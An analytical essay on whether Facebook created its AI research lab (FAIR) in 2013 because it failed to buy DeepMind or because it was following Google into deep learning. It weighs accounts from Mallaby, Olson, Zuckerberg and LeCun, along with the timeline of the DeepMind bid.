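# Was Facebook AI Research a Reaction to DeepMind?

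## The dispute and the events behind it

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) is an AI laboratory that Facebook, now Meta, announced in December 2013 and later renamed Fundamental AI Research. Its first director was Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had spent more than 25 years on an approach to machine learning that had long been unfashionable. Shortly before the announcement, Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind, a small London company whose founders wanted to build a machine with the general intelligence of a person. The bid failed, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The question is whether Facebook built FAIR because it had lost DeepMind or would have built it anyway.

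Whether Facebook created Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in reaction to DeepMind matters to a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some of them believe that their own community sped up the technology it feared by talking up the power of future AI and by helping to found and fund laboratories. One defence is that the laboratories would have come anyway. FAIR seems to support this, since a rich company hired a director with no patience for talk of catastrophe, and the laboratory went on to do leading work. But DeepMind is one of the laboratories that the worried community is supposed to have helped start. If Facebook built FAIR because of DeepMind, then FAIR is a product of that community's influence and a poor example of what would have happened without it.

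### The companies and what they wanted

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, personally helped recruit for the new laboratory. Demis Hassabis, his counterpart at DeepMind, had designed computer games and studied neuroscience before founding the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google already had its own deep-learning research team, Google Brain, which it kept separate from DeepMind until 2023.

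Facebook also formed a small deep-learning team, the Facebook AI Group, in September 2013, before it hired LeCun. Press reports at the time did not always distinguish this team from the laboratory. IT Security Guru (2013) reported on 10 December that Facebook had created a new lab "dubbed AI Group" and hired LeCun to direct it, whereas Business Insider's *Facebook Just Hired A Man Who Teaches Computers To Think* dated the lab to September and said LeCun was joining to run it. The date matters because if the lab already existed in September, its cause must be earlier. In this report, "Facebook AI Group" means the September team and "FAIR" means the laboratory under LeCun.

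All these companies wanted deep learning, which is machine learning with artificial neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer beneath it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the layer above. To train the network, a programmer feeds it examples, measures how wrong its answers are, and uses an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many adjustments, the network can detect useful features that nobody specified. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Facebook turns to machine learning* (2013), compared this to the visual cortex: the first layers pick out simple features such as edges, later layers combine them into parts of objects, and the top layers recognise the whole scene.

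Hinton and LeCun had been working on such networks since the 1980s, but it took a result in 2012 to persuade companies. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep network that got 15.3% of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Few of the ideas in the network were new. Lawrence attributed its success to the amount of data that had become available, but the fast graphics processors used to train it also helped.

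The commercial use was obvious. Hinton's team set up a company, DNNresearch, which Google quickly bought, and Google+ users could soon search their own photographs for bicycles, dogs or sunsets. Facebook held an enormous collection of photographs and already used simpler machine learning to place adverts and rank the news feed. Four days after LeCun's announcement, Lawrence described the new laboratory as "Mark Zuckerberg's response to Google's move", meaning the purchase of DNNresearch. The idea that FAIR was a reaction therefore dates from the week it was announced, but in this early version Facebook was reacting to Google, not DeepMind.

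### Wanting AGI and fearing it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Two kinds of people have cared about it enough to shape institutions. AGI-motivated people set out to build it, whether or not they think it is dangerous. AI-risk-influenced people make some of their choices partly because they worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Much of the confusion about FAIR comes from treating the two groups as one, perhaps because people at DeepMind often belonged to both.

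LeCun's case shows that someone can aim to build AGI without fearing it. Fortune (2020) reported that he set FAIR up with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. That makes him AGI-motivated in substance, though the term AGI was unpopular at Facebook, and Jerome Pesenti, who by then ran the company's AI work, hated it. Lawrence likewise wrote in 2013 that Facebook was "targeting full-scale artificial intelligence, something that could compete with a human". But LeCun has never shown much sympathy for fears about AGI. He told CNN (2018) that AI was nowhere near what he calls a "Terminator scenario", and that even extraordinary AI systems would lack human drives unless somebody built them in. By 2023, he was calling people who predicted doom "preposterous" (Fortune, 2023). These remarks came five and ten years after FAIR began, so they are indirect evidence of what he thought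 when he took the job, but there is no sign that he was once worried and then stopped.

Shane Legg belongs in both categories. According to *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, Legg took part in LessWrong early on and gave talks warning about the risk from AGI before he helped found a company to build it. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", meaning the people who expected machine intelligence to run away from human control or comprehension. In the same passage, Mallaby says Hassabis shared their assumption that a single, unrivalled project offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis evidently picked up part of their worry without joining them, which complicates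 any attempt to sort founders by whether they were influenced.

The rationalist community held this view most firmly. It grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the website LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, a small organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Wikipedia's *Rationalist community* lists its common interests as statistics, transhumanism, effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and reducing the risk that AGI poses to human existence. Not everyone who worries about AI belongs to the community, but it is the group whose influence on DeepMind's history people argue about.

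### Who says the worriers sped things up

The accusation comes largely from inside the rationalist community. *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted a blunt version by habryka and Ben Pace from LessWrong. They wrote that the rationalist community, effective altruism and the ideas of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a large effect on how soon powerful AI would arrive. They said they would prefer, with some uncertainty, a world in which none of the three companies existed. The Marginal Revolution blogger agreed about the influence and offered congratulations on it.

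Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a similar claim. In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), he wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, including by helping DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. The newsletter's writer read this as retaliation against Yudkowsky, who two months earlier had all but blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity. The post is weak evidence of how badly DeepMind needed the help, because Altman wanted to score a point and had not witnessed the events of 2010.

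*What just happened?* is a much longer indictment, less about founding than about what came after. The former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher recounts how people who described their work as alignment research advanced the language models of all three companies, often reasoning that somebody else would do it if they did not. The researcher replies that "the main potential 'someone else's were also researchers nominally motivated by alignment". If that were true of the whole industry, the excuse would be circular. FAIR is relevant because LeCun and Zuckerberg seem to be a "someone else" from outside that group.

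Others in the same forums think the whole effect was small. They argue that Hinton, LeCun and Hassabis would have been working on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, and that someone was bound to try large neural networks as computing got cheaper. Guesses at the speed-up range from about six months to about five years, and they rest more on intuitions about what would otherwise have happened than on records. None of these writers makes the point about FAIR, and no published essay seems to.

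### The argument and the objection

Anyone who cites FAIR as evidence that such laboratories spring up by themselves has to be claiming something like this:

1. FAIR became a frontier lab, that is, a laboratory able to build AI models at or near the most capable of their time.
2. The founders of FAIR were not AI-risk-influenced.
3. So frontier labs arise without that influence.

The conclusion can be read in a weak or a strong sense. The weak reading is that a frontier lab can arise without people influenced by concerns about AI risk, and a single genuine case would establish it. The strong reading is that without such people, frontier labs would have arisen at about the same time and in about the same number, and one case is very little evidence for that. People who want to show that the rationalist community did not speed up AI need something close to the strong reading.

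There is also an unstated assumption, that the worry about AI could reach FAIR only through the minds of its founders. The objection denies this. Influence can travel through a competitor, and LeCun might have thought the whole subject absurd while holding a job that existed because other people took it seriously. As a chain, the objection runs:

1. Facebook set up FAIR because it had lost DeepMind.
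2. DeepMind existed because of AI-risk-influenced people.
3. Nothing else would have led Facebook to set up FAIR.
4. So FAIR would not have existed without AI-risk-influenced people, and it is no evidence of what happens in their absence.

The conclusion depends on an easily overlooked claim, that nothing else would have produced FAIR. Losing DeepMind might have moved Zuckerberg to act in the autumn of 2013, but Google's purchase of DNNresearch might have moved him by the following spring anyway. In that case, losing DeepMind caused FAIR, but FAIR would have been founded without it. The same question applies to DeepMind, since its founders might have found other money, or other founders might have started something like it.

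A chain of this kind is also less likely than it feels. A reader who thought each of the three links 70% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Still, the objection can matter without being probable. Anyone who offers FAIR as an independent case should give some reason to think it is independent, and a one-in-three chance that it is not considerably reduces its value as evidence.

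### What "reaction" can mean

Much of the disagreement goes away once "reaction" is defined precisely. An event can cause a laboratory to be founded that otherwise would not have been. It can cause a laboratory to be founded earlier than it otherwise would have been. Or it can change a laboratory's director, budget, aims or freedom to publish without affecting whether or when it is founded.

The objection requires that losing DeepMind caused Facebook to create FAIR. If the loss only brought FAIR forward, then a frontier lab would have arisen at Facebook without the rationalist community, and the remaining question is how much later. A delay of three months would barely affect the argument from FAIR, while a delay of five years would leave little of its strong reading. The loss could also have shaped FAIR, which is a subtler case. Suppose Facebook would have had an AI group by the end of 2013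 anyway, but one that tuned adverts and sorted photographs. Then the group's existence would owe nothing to DeepMind, but its ambition might, and without that ambition it might never have become a frontier lab.

Whether DeepMind caused FAIR or affected its timing depends on what Facebook was planning before it bid for DeepMind, and on what other pressures it faced. Whether DeepMind shaped FAIR depends on how the laboratory differed from what the company had done before, and it certainly did differ. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, told Fortune in 2020 that the company had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product and that the decision to create FAIR was a big change, but he did not give DeepMind as the reason in that report. Not every feature of FAIR that seems connected to DeepMind is evidence of its influence. Lawrence explained in 2013 that Facebook spread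 its laboratories across the world so that leading researchers could join without moving far, and that the New York office was a couple of blocks from where LeCun already worked. FAIR's planned site in London, DeepMind's home city, was therefore not necessarily a result of the failed bid.

### Dates, 2010 to January 2014

- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- 2011: Google starts the team that becomes Google Brain.
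- July 2012: Facebook holds its first "Academic Summit" for outside researchers, in Menlo Park.
- Autumn 2012: Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton win the ImageNet contest.
- March 2013: Google buys DNNresearch.
- September 2013: Facebook forms the Facebook AI Group.
- Late 2013: Facebook's bid for DeepMind fails.
- 8 December 2013: Zuckerberg hosts a reception for researchers at NIPS, the main neural-network conference.
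- 9 December 2013: LeCun announces the new laboratory and his appointment as its director.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.

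## The case that Facebook built its lab because it lost DeepMind

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and in the excerpt printed by the Wall Street Journal, that after Hassabis rejected him, Zuckerberg turned to LeCun to assemble the team he could not buy. If Mallaby is right, Facebook set up FAIR because it had lost DeepMind, which is the first step in the argument against treating FAIR as an independent case. Mallaby spoke to people who took part in the negotiations, and the story of the bid makes his claim easy to believe.

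### The bid

DeepMind was short of money by 2013. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, the company started with enough but gradually ran low, and Peter Thiel, who had invested in 2010, had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked that fundraising took time from research. The company's attempts to earn income were haphazard. Parmy Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her *Supremacy* (2024), describes a website that was to use deep learning to give fashion advice, and a video game about astronauts racing to the Moon, which was almost ready for the iPhone when Facebook's offer arrived.

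Meanwhile, richer companies were trying to hire DeepMind's staff. DeepMind paid its researchers about $100,000 a year, and Google and Facebook offered several times as much. Legg recalled that famous people called his researchers out of the blue and offered to triple their salaries. A former employee told Olson that Zuckerberg was one of the callers. A former member of the team thought that DeepMind had to sell because its rivals would otherwise have torn it apart.

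According to Mallaby, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, approached DeepMind in June 2013. Elon Musk, a DeepMind investor, may have helped prompt the approach by boasting to Page about his stake. Talks with Google continued into the autumn, and DeepMind used Facebook as a second potential buyer. With only one buyer, DeepMind would have had to accept Google's terms or go without a deal, which it could not do for long.

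Zuckerberg has confirmed this part of the story. In a clip from an August 2024 interview, transcribed with Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024), he said that Hassabis had skilfully played him off against Google to push up the price, and that he respected Hassabis for it. Zuckerberg has no obvious motive to invent a story in which somebody used him.

Facebook was a natural second bidder. Zuckerberg had paid $1 billion for Instagram about a year earlier and would soon agree to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp. Olson attributes his interest in DeepMind to advertising, which brought in about 98% of Facebook's revenue. Better software for choosing which photos, posts and videos to show people would keep them on the site longer, so Facebook could sell more adverts.

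DeepMind's speciality, reinforcement learning, suited that purpose. In this method, a program tries out actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and learns to choose rewarding actions more often. The Timelines Wiki records that in December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Breakout and Pong, two games for the 1977 Atari console, by watching the screen and then beat human players. Soon after his appointment, LeCun told ML Ball, in an interview for NYU's Center for Data Science, that similar techniques could choose the stories in a user's Facebook news feed, with a click on the "Like" button as the reward.

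Amin Zoufonoun, who handled acquisitions for Facebook, offered DeepMind a low price per share and large signing bonuses. Payment for shares goes to all shareholders, including outside investors. Signing bonuses go only to people who come to work for the buyer, and they usually have to stay for some years to keep the money. Such an offer therefore pays the staff well and the investors badly, as one would expect from a buyer who wanted the people and had little use for the rest of the company.

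Zoufonoun also dismissed DeepMind's concerns about governance, meaning who would control its technology after a sale. According to Olson, Suleyman proposed a board, separate from an ordinary board of directors, to ensure that the owner developed AI safely and ethically. Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea at first, but Suleyman persuaded them. Hassabis then told Zuckerberg that DeepMind was for sale only if such a board had the right to control any superintelligence DeepMind might build. Zuckerberg would not agree.

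Hassabis used the dinner to find out how much AI mattered to Zuckerberg, and concluded that it did not matter enough. Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, so Hassabis turned him down, although Facebook was offering more money than Google. In the reviewer's reading, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

### From Hassabis to LeCun

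Zuckerberg had wanted a complete AI laboratory and had been ready to pay a very large sum for DeepMind, which sold nothing. After its head refused him, he appears to have looked for another way to get one. In December he announced that he had hired another leading scientist to build a laboratory from scratch.

The size of Facebook's offer for DeepMind helps explain why LeCun could serve as a substitute. DeepMind had about 75 employees in December 2013, according to Forbes as cited by the Timelines Wiki, and Olson puts Zuckerberg's offer at $800 million. Hiring 75 researchers at $300,000 each, three times DeepMind's salary, would have cost Facebook $22.5 million a year, so $800 million would have paid them for about 35 years. Zuckerberg could have hired such people individually at any time, but the larger sum would have bought a team that already worked together under a leader its members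 had chosen to follow. LeCun was one of the few people whose reputation could attract researchers in large numbers.

Mallaby adds two episodes that show how close the two laboratories were. Hassabis, who had recently said no to Zuckerberg, and LeCun, who had said yes, had an exchange at the December conference where Facebook was celebrating its new laboratory. Facebook also tried to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher. This fits the idea that Facebook, having failed to buy DeepMind, was trying to hire its researchers one by one. But Kavukcuoglu had written his doctorate under LeCun at New York University, and new directors tend to call their best former students first, so LeCun would probably have wanted him even if Zuckerberg had never heard of DeepMind.

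Zuckerberg's own words are better evidence. He began by saying that Facebook had started its work on AI with FAIR, then said he had wanted to buy DeepMind "but they went to Google", told the story about the price, and continued, "So we kind of did it ourselves". He added that because Facebook had not ended up with "this closed lab", it had attracted academics, who laid the foundation for its open approach. He evidently thinks of FAIR as what he got in place of DeepMind. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg gives props to DeepMind's CEO for using him* (2024) drew the same conclusion, writing that Facebook launched FAIR "instead of acquiring DeepMind".

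Zuckerberg made the remark in passing, though, almost eleven years after the events, at South Park Commons, a technology community in San Francisco, and he did not elaborate. Taken literally, it also gets the order wrong. Facebook announced FAIR some weeks before Google bought DeepMind, so the purchase cannot have been the reason. At most, Facebook started the laboratory because Hassabis had made it clear that he would not sell to the company. People often compress stories this way, and doing so does not make the remark false, but the causal claim rests entirely on the word "so", and a listener should not read too much into it.

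None of these accounts spells out a better argument for Mallaby's view. On the evidence of the dinner, Zuckerberg regarded AI in the autumn of 2013 as one promising technology among several. By the time he was recruiting LeCun, he wanted, as LeCun told Ball, to "start an advanced research lab with very, very ambitious goals". LeCun later said in Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab* that Zuckerberg had offered him something close to "carte blanche" and expected the best AI research laboratory in the world. If both descriptions are accurate, something changed Zuckerberg's mind in between, and the obvious candidate is his meeting with Hassabis. Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Facebook because it did not take AI seriously enough, and Zuckerberg had learned that Google did.

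Whether it happened that way depends on how interested Zuckerberg was in AI at the dinner, and his indifference is easy to exaggerate. He was offering hundreds of millions of dollars for a company with no product, which would be odd if he were lukewarm about its technology. He was also enthusiastic about virtual reality, and Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, but that doesn't rule out enthusiasm for AI. Hassabis wanted someone who thought AI mattered more than everything else, and Zuckerberg could have fallen short of that and still wanted a very good AI laboratory.

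A second, deeper difficulty is that the stronger the case that FAIR was a replacement for DeepMind, the stronger the case that Zuckerberg already wanted such a lab before he lost DeepMind. Mallaby's story supports the objection only if Zuckerberg got his wish for an ambitious laboratory from DeepMind, rather than having it already. The only evidence that he did is the contrast between the dinner and the offer to LeCun. His remark, "I did want to buy DeepMind," doesn't show where the wish came from.

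### When the talks took place

The argument holds only if the talks failed before Facebook committed to a laboratory, and reports of the dates differ by a year.

The Timelines Wiki dates Facebook's failed attempt to buy DeepMind to December 2012, citing the Guardian, which relied on Forbes. But Daily Research News, also citing Forbes, reported that Google had failed to buy DeepMind in 2012, and did not mention Facebook. Either at least one of the two outlets misread Forbes, or both companies failed to buy DeepMind in 2012 and then competed for it again in 2013. Daily Research News also dated DeepMind's founding to 2011, a year late, so it was not careful with dates.

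The reporting closest to the negotiations suggests that Facebook's talks with DeepMind took place in 2013. Amir Efrati, citing several people familiar with the negotiations, broke the story of the rivalry in The Information on 26 January 2014 under the headline "Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board". ETCentric's *Deep Learning* (2014), published five days later, quotes his report that Facebook was in "serious acquisition talks with DeepMind late last year", meaning late 2013. This fits Mallaby's account, in which Page made an approach in June and talks followed in the autumn. It also fits Olson's chapter, which doesn't date the offer but puts it about a year after Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012. Zuckerberg's remark makes sense only if Facebook and Google were bidding at roughly the same time.

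The December 2012 date is exactly one year too early, probably because of an error somewhere between Forbes, the Guardian and the wiki. It would also have been a poor time for such a bid, since the Toronto team had won the ImageNet contest only weeks earlier and Google had not yet bought DNNresearch. Facebook and DeepMind may have had an early conversation in 2012, but there is no good evidence of a failed bid.

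Hassabis refused Facebook's bid in late 2013, after Facebook had formed its AI Group, a deep-learning team, in September. The loss of DeepMind therefore cannot explain the group, though a failed bid in 2012 could have. The refusal can explain only what came afterwards, the hiring of LeCun and the creation of a laboratory with larger aims.

The week the talks ended is less clear, because "late last year" could mean before or after the 9 December announcement. If Facebook and DeepMind were still talking when LeCun took the job, Facebook would have been setting up FAIR alongside its bid, and Mallaby's causal claim would fail. Only Mallaby explicitly says that the rejection came first, though his order is plausible because Zuckerberg appears to have had DeepMind's answer by the conference.

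### Who ended them, and at what price

Accounts differ on who ended the talks. Mallaby writes that Hassabis walked away after deciding that Zuckerberg fell short, while Olson writes that the talks collapsed after Zuckerberg refused the safety board. Efrati's sources did not know, or would not say, why the talks had failed, and Business Insider wrote in 2024 that the early reports had left the matter unclear.

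Both versions could be true. Hassabis could have set a condition and taken Zuckerberg's refusal as further proof of what he had concluded at dinner. For the origin of FAIR, the difference is one of emphasis. If Hassabis ended the talks, Zuckerberg had been turned down, and "reaction" is a fair word. If Zuckerberg ended them, he had decided he would rather get an AI laboratory some other way than accept the condition, and he might already have had LeCun, or someone like him, in mind.

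Olson and Mallaby contradict each other more seriously about the order of the bids. In Olson's account, Facebook makes the first offer, Musk then proposes to pay in Tesla shares, and Google emails after that. In Mallaby's, Page made contact in June, before the Facebook talks, and Musk made his attempt in early 2014. Mallaby's order is better because Hassabis could not have played Zuckerberg off against Google before Google had shown an interest, and Zuckerberg himself says Hassabis did this. Olson may have arranged her chapters by subject and saved Google for the next one. Her order is wrong, but her details about the board and the offer can still be right.

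If Facebook had come first, Zuckerberg would have found DeepMind on his own. In Mallaby's account, DeepMind instead brought Facebook in to improve its own bargaining position, and so helped raise Zuckerberg's interest in this kind of laboratory. This slightly favours the reaction view, but Facebook was already looking for people in the field, and Zuckerberg had reportedly been phoning DeepMind's researchers.

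Payne (2014) noted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* that Google confirmed the deal to Re/code, a technology news site, but declined to give a price. Re/code put it at $400 million and called the deal largely an acquisition of talent, which Page had led himself. Efrati's figure was more than $500 million. The Guardian's headline gave £400 million, about $660 million at the time, which is consistent with Efrati's figure. The number 400 in both the Re/code and Guardian reports suggests that somebody mixed up pounds and dollars, though the lower figure might also leave out payments that the higher ones include. The safest estimate is something over $500 million.

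Facebook offered more than Google, but how much more is uncertain. One person familiar with the proposal told Olson that it was worth $800 million, not including the bonuses that founders usually receive for staying on. This conflicts with Mallaby's account, in which bonuses made up for a low share price. If Facebook had offered $800 million before bonuses, the shares would have sold for more than Google paid by any reported figure, and the investors would have had no reason to complain. Perhaps the $800 million already included the bonuses and Olson's source misdescribed it.

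In every account, Facebook lost DeepMind for reasons other than money. Zuckerberg still had the funds after the talks, and he had learned that the people he wanted cared about other things, such as computing power, freedom to do research and a chief executive who shared their view of what AI was for. LeCun's terms, which included keeping his post at New York University, were easier to meet than DeepMind's demand for a board with power over superintelligence.

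### Whose story it is

Mallaby's excerpt rests largely on interviews with people from DeepMind's side. Hassabis knows why he turned down Facebook and what he asked at dinner. But the claim that Facebook built its lab because it lost DeepMind depends on Zuckerberg's reasons for hiring LeCun, and DeepMind's people can only guess at those. They also have some reason to favor this explanation, since it is flattering to DeepMind.

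The excerpt also includes details that weaken its own claim. Mallaby writes that Zuckerberg was courting AI researchers before the talks with DeepMind began. Mallaby also calls one occasion in Zuckerberg's pursuit of LeCun "another recruitment dinner." "Another" may refer back to the dinner with Hassabis, in which case LeCun came second. Or it may mean that Zuckerberg held such dinners regularly, in which case LeCun could have been to one earlier. The wording doesn't settle whether Facebook first approached LeCun before or after Hassabis said no, which would be the most useful fact to know.

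Facebook established FAIR in reaction to Google's aggressive tactics and hired LeCun to compete with Google, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the field by New York Times reporter Cade Metz. Metz also describes conversations inside the company in which Zuckerberg wanted to lead the field and Schroepfer cared more about concrete results. The summary may oversimplify his account, but it doesn't support the idea that DeepMind was the cause. Metz is unlikely to have overlooked DeepMind, since Hassabis is one of the people whose rivalries he follows. Of the three books, only Mallaby's clearly links the loss of DeepMind to the hiring of LeCun. Olson's chapter on the bid follows Hassabis to Google and doesn't connect the failed talks to FAIR.

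LeCun's own account, given soon after he took the job, is the closest thing to testimony from Facebook's side. He told Ball that Facebook had wanted advice about how to get into deep learning, and had called him and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and another pioneer of the method. Someone then put him in touch with Schroepfer. Facebook asked whether he would join, and he said that he was happy at the university and did not want to leave New York, but he suggested other people when asked. He then talked to Zuckerberg by phone "about the fact that he wanted to create a research lab", and again declined to move. Eventually, on a trip to California, he visited Facebook and talked to Zuckerberg in person, and the company accepted his conditions.

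LeCun did not mention DeepMind, but this is weak evidence, because he may not have known much about Facebook's confidential attempt to buy it and, as a new employee, would not have discussed it if he had. His silence in Popular Science about two years later is slightly stronger evidence, because the press had reported the bid by then. The magazine's account begins in 2013, with Zuckerberg, Schroepfer and other executives assessing what Facebook would need for the next ten or twenty years, and then turns to the hiring of LeCun. But the article is a friendly profile written with Facebook's help, and companies seldom bring up a rejected offer in such profiles.

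LeCun describes a sequence of at least five steps: a request for advice, a conversation with Schroepfer, a refusal and a list of other candidates, a telephone call with Zuckerberg, and a visit. Facebook then had to agree terms with him and with New York University. Rob Lever's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013), which reported the announcement on 9 December, described a partnership with the university for a new centre, and universities usually take more than a few days to arrange such partnerships. All of this could easily fit into two or three months, but hardly into two or three weeks.

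If the talks with DeepMind broke down in November, Facebook had probably been in touch with LeCun while it still hoped to buy the company. At least its request for advice is likely to have come before the refusal. LeCun could then have been a consultant first, and a candidate to run a laboratory only after Hassabis dropped out. In that case, Mallaby's claim would be right in the sense that losing DeepMind turned a conversation about deep learning into an offer of a laboratory. It would be wrong if Zuckerberg had told LeCun on the telephone, before Hassabis dropped out, that he wanted to create a laboratory. LeCun did not give the date of that call.

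The failed bid probably made Zuckerberg more eager to hire LeCun and more willing to meet his terms, and it may have raised his ambitions for the laboratory. It may also have given him the idea of having one, but the only direct statement that it did comes from a book whose informants were mostly on DeepMind's side of the negotiations.

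## The case that Facebook was following Google into deep learning

Facebook had a deep-learning team at work eleven weeks before it announced FAIR, and probably before Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down. FAIR may therefore have a simpler explanation than DeepMind. On this account, Facebook wanted deep learning for its own products, saw that Google was far ahead, and started a team to catch up. The team quickly did well, and Zuckerberg decided to build a laboratory. Facebook's failed attempt to buy DeepMind was an expensive way to try to catch up faster.

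### The team of September 2013

MIT Technology Review described the team on 20 September 2013, in an article that Salon also ran as *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts*. Eight people had recently started work, and the main example of what they might improve was the news feed. Facebook's existing software chose 30 to 60 updates from the roughly 1,500 that an average user could have seen. Schroepfer said Facebook had to get better at choosing, because users had more friends than before and kept checking their phones for a few minutes at a time. He thought deep learning could also help people organise their photographs or pick the best one to share.

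Facebook had reason to worry about its feed. In *Facebook seeks to get smarter with big data* (Lever, 2013), James Hendler, who ran a data institute at Rensselaer, said people were reportedly leaving the site because its filter hid posts from friends that they wanted to see. Researchers had been guessing for some time that the company would have to hire AI specialists to fix the filter.

All this suggests a product team, but Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager who was helping to assemble the group, said it would also do general research on deep learning and make it public. He thought Facebook could contribute what it had learned from building systems for very large data sets, because engineers who want to train larger networks have to design the hardware and software together.

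Zuckerberg described a grander aim to investors on 30 October. According to Facebook's *Q3 FY2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), the company had formed the Facebook AI Group in September to do "world-class artificial intelligence research" using everything people had shared on the site. He wanted the group to make sense of that material and answer people's questions. The group and Graph Search, a tool for searching the connections between Facebook's users, both served a goal he had announced on the previous quarter's call, "understanding the world". Facebook had just begun testing a version of Graph Search that searched the text of about 1.2 trillion posts. A program that answers questions from posts has to work out what they mean, and deep learning looked like the best way to do that.

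On the same call, Zuckerberg mentioned the purchase of Mobile Technologies, a speech recognition and translation company. He said it would extend Facebook's work in the field "beyond just photo recognition to voice". By the end of October, then, he regarded AI research as something Facebook was already doing and expanding through acquisitions.

### Ranzato and the others

The most important recruit was Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a researcher from Google Brain. In his CV, Ranzato (2025) says he left Google and joined Facebook in September 2013, the month Facebook formed the group. He had finished his doctorate under LeCun in 2009 and then worked for Hinton in Toronto for two years. At Google he worked on vision and speech, the two fields Zuckerberg named to investors.

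LeCun may have recommended Ranzato to Facebook. He told Ball that Facebook first called him for advice on "how to get into deep learning", and that he gave the company names of good people when he declined to join. A company with no deep-learning team is more likely to ask for that advice than one that has just set one up. Ranzato would have been an obvious name to suggest, since he was LeCun's former student and the two gave a tutorial together at a machine-learning conference in 2013. If this guess is right, Facebook had approached LeCun by the summer, well before Hassabis refused to sell. However, LeCun gave no dates, and a company with eight newcomers might still have asked an expert for advice.

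It is harder to say who else was in the team. Yaniv Taigman joined Facebook in 2012, when it bought Face.com, which he had co-founded. According to his Facebook AI profile, he worked on recognising faces and helped start FAIR, but the profile does not mention the group of eight. He, Ranzato and two others wrote the 2014 paper on DeepFace, Facebook's face-recognition system, which Popular Science reported was more than 97% accurate. Before Ranzato arrived, some of Facebook's engineers had also been trying out convolutional networks, which LeCun invented and which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. According to a CNN article reprinted by Machine Learning Times, the company was "already dabbling in deep learning" when LeCun established his laboratory.

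Ranzato's contacts are also relevant to Facebook's attempt to hire Kavukcuoglu from DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu and Ranzato had published two papers with LeCun in 2009. Rob Fergus, who co-wrote one of them, joined FAIR from New York University together with LeCun. Facebook was hiring from a group of people who had worked together for years, one of whom happened to be at DeepMind.

### What Google had already done

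Google had a lead of about two years. It started Google Brain in 2011, and Ranzato joined the company that October. He worked on DistBelief, Google's system for training a large neural network on many computers at once, and co-wrote the 2012 paper about a network that learned to recognise cats in unlabelled stills from YouTube videos. Older kinds of machine learning needed experts to choose which image features the program should use and to label the examples, so a program that needed neither was attractive to a company with billions of unlabelled photographs.

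Google then used the same technology to reduce errors in its voice-recognition services. Elliot Turner, whose company sold deep-learning software, told MIT Technology Review that new techniques in speech or vision had typically improved results by a fraction of a percent, whereas deep learning was improving them by 30% or more. If a speech program gets 20 words in 100 wrong, a 30% reduction in errors leaves 14 wrong, while a half-percent reduction leaves 19.9, a change no user would notice.

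Hinton was the third part of Google's lead. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, describes how Hinton sold DNNresearch from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012, during the main neural-network conference. The company consisted of Hinton and two students and had no products. A Toronto lawyer had told him he could get a high price by hiring a professional negotiator, who might annoy the buyers, or by holding an auction. According to a retelling on 3M's health-technology blog, Google won with a bid of $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person.

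Facebook did not bid in the December 2012 auction for Geoffrey Hinton's company. The four bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, which was then two years old and had far less money than the others. Facebook's absence does not prove that it had no interest, since it may not have known about the auction, or Hinton may not have thought of it as a likely buyer. But it does suggest that the people who knew the field best did not expect Facebook to pay for deep learning. Nine months later, Facebook had hired a member of Google Brain and formed a team around him.

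The events of those nine months suggest that Google was a more likely cause than DeepMind. Google completed its purchase of DNNresearch in March 2013 and put the technology into photo search on Google+, its social network. Facebook had far more photographs than Google+ but could not yet search them this way. DeepMind had published nothing that would have alarmed a social network company, and it did not show its Atari program until December. Zuckerberg could have heard about DeepMind's work privately, but anyone could use Google's photo search.

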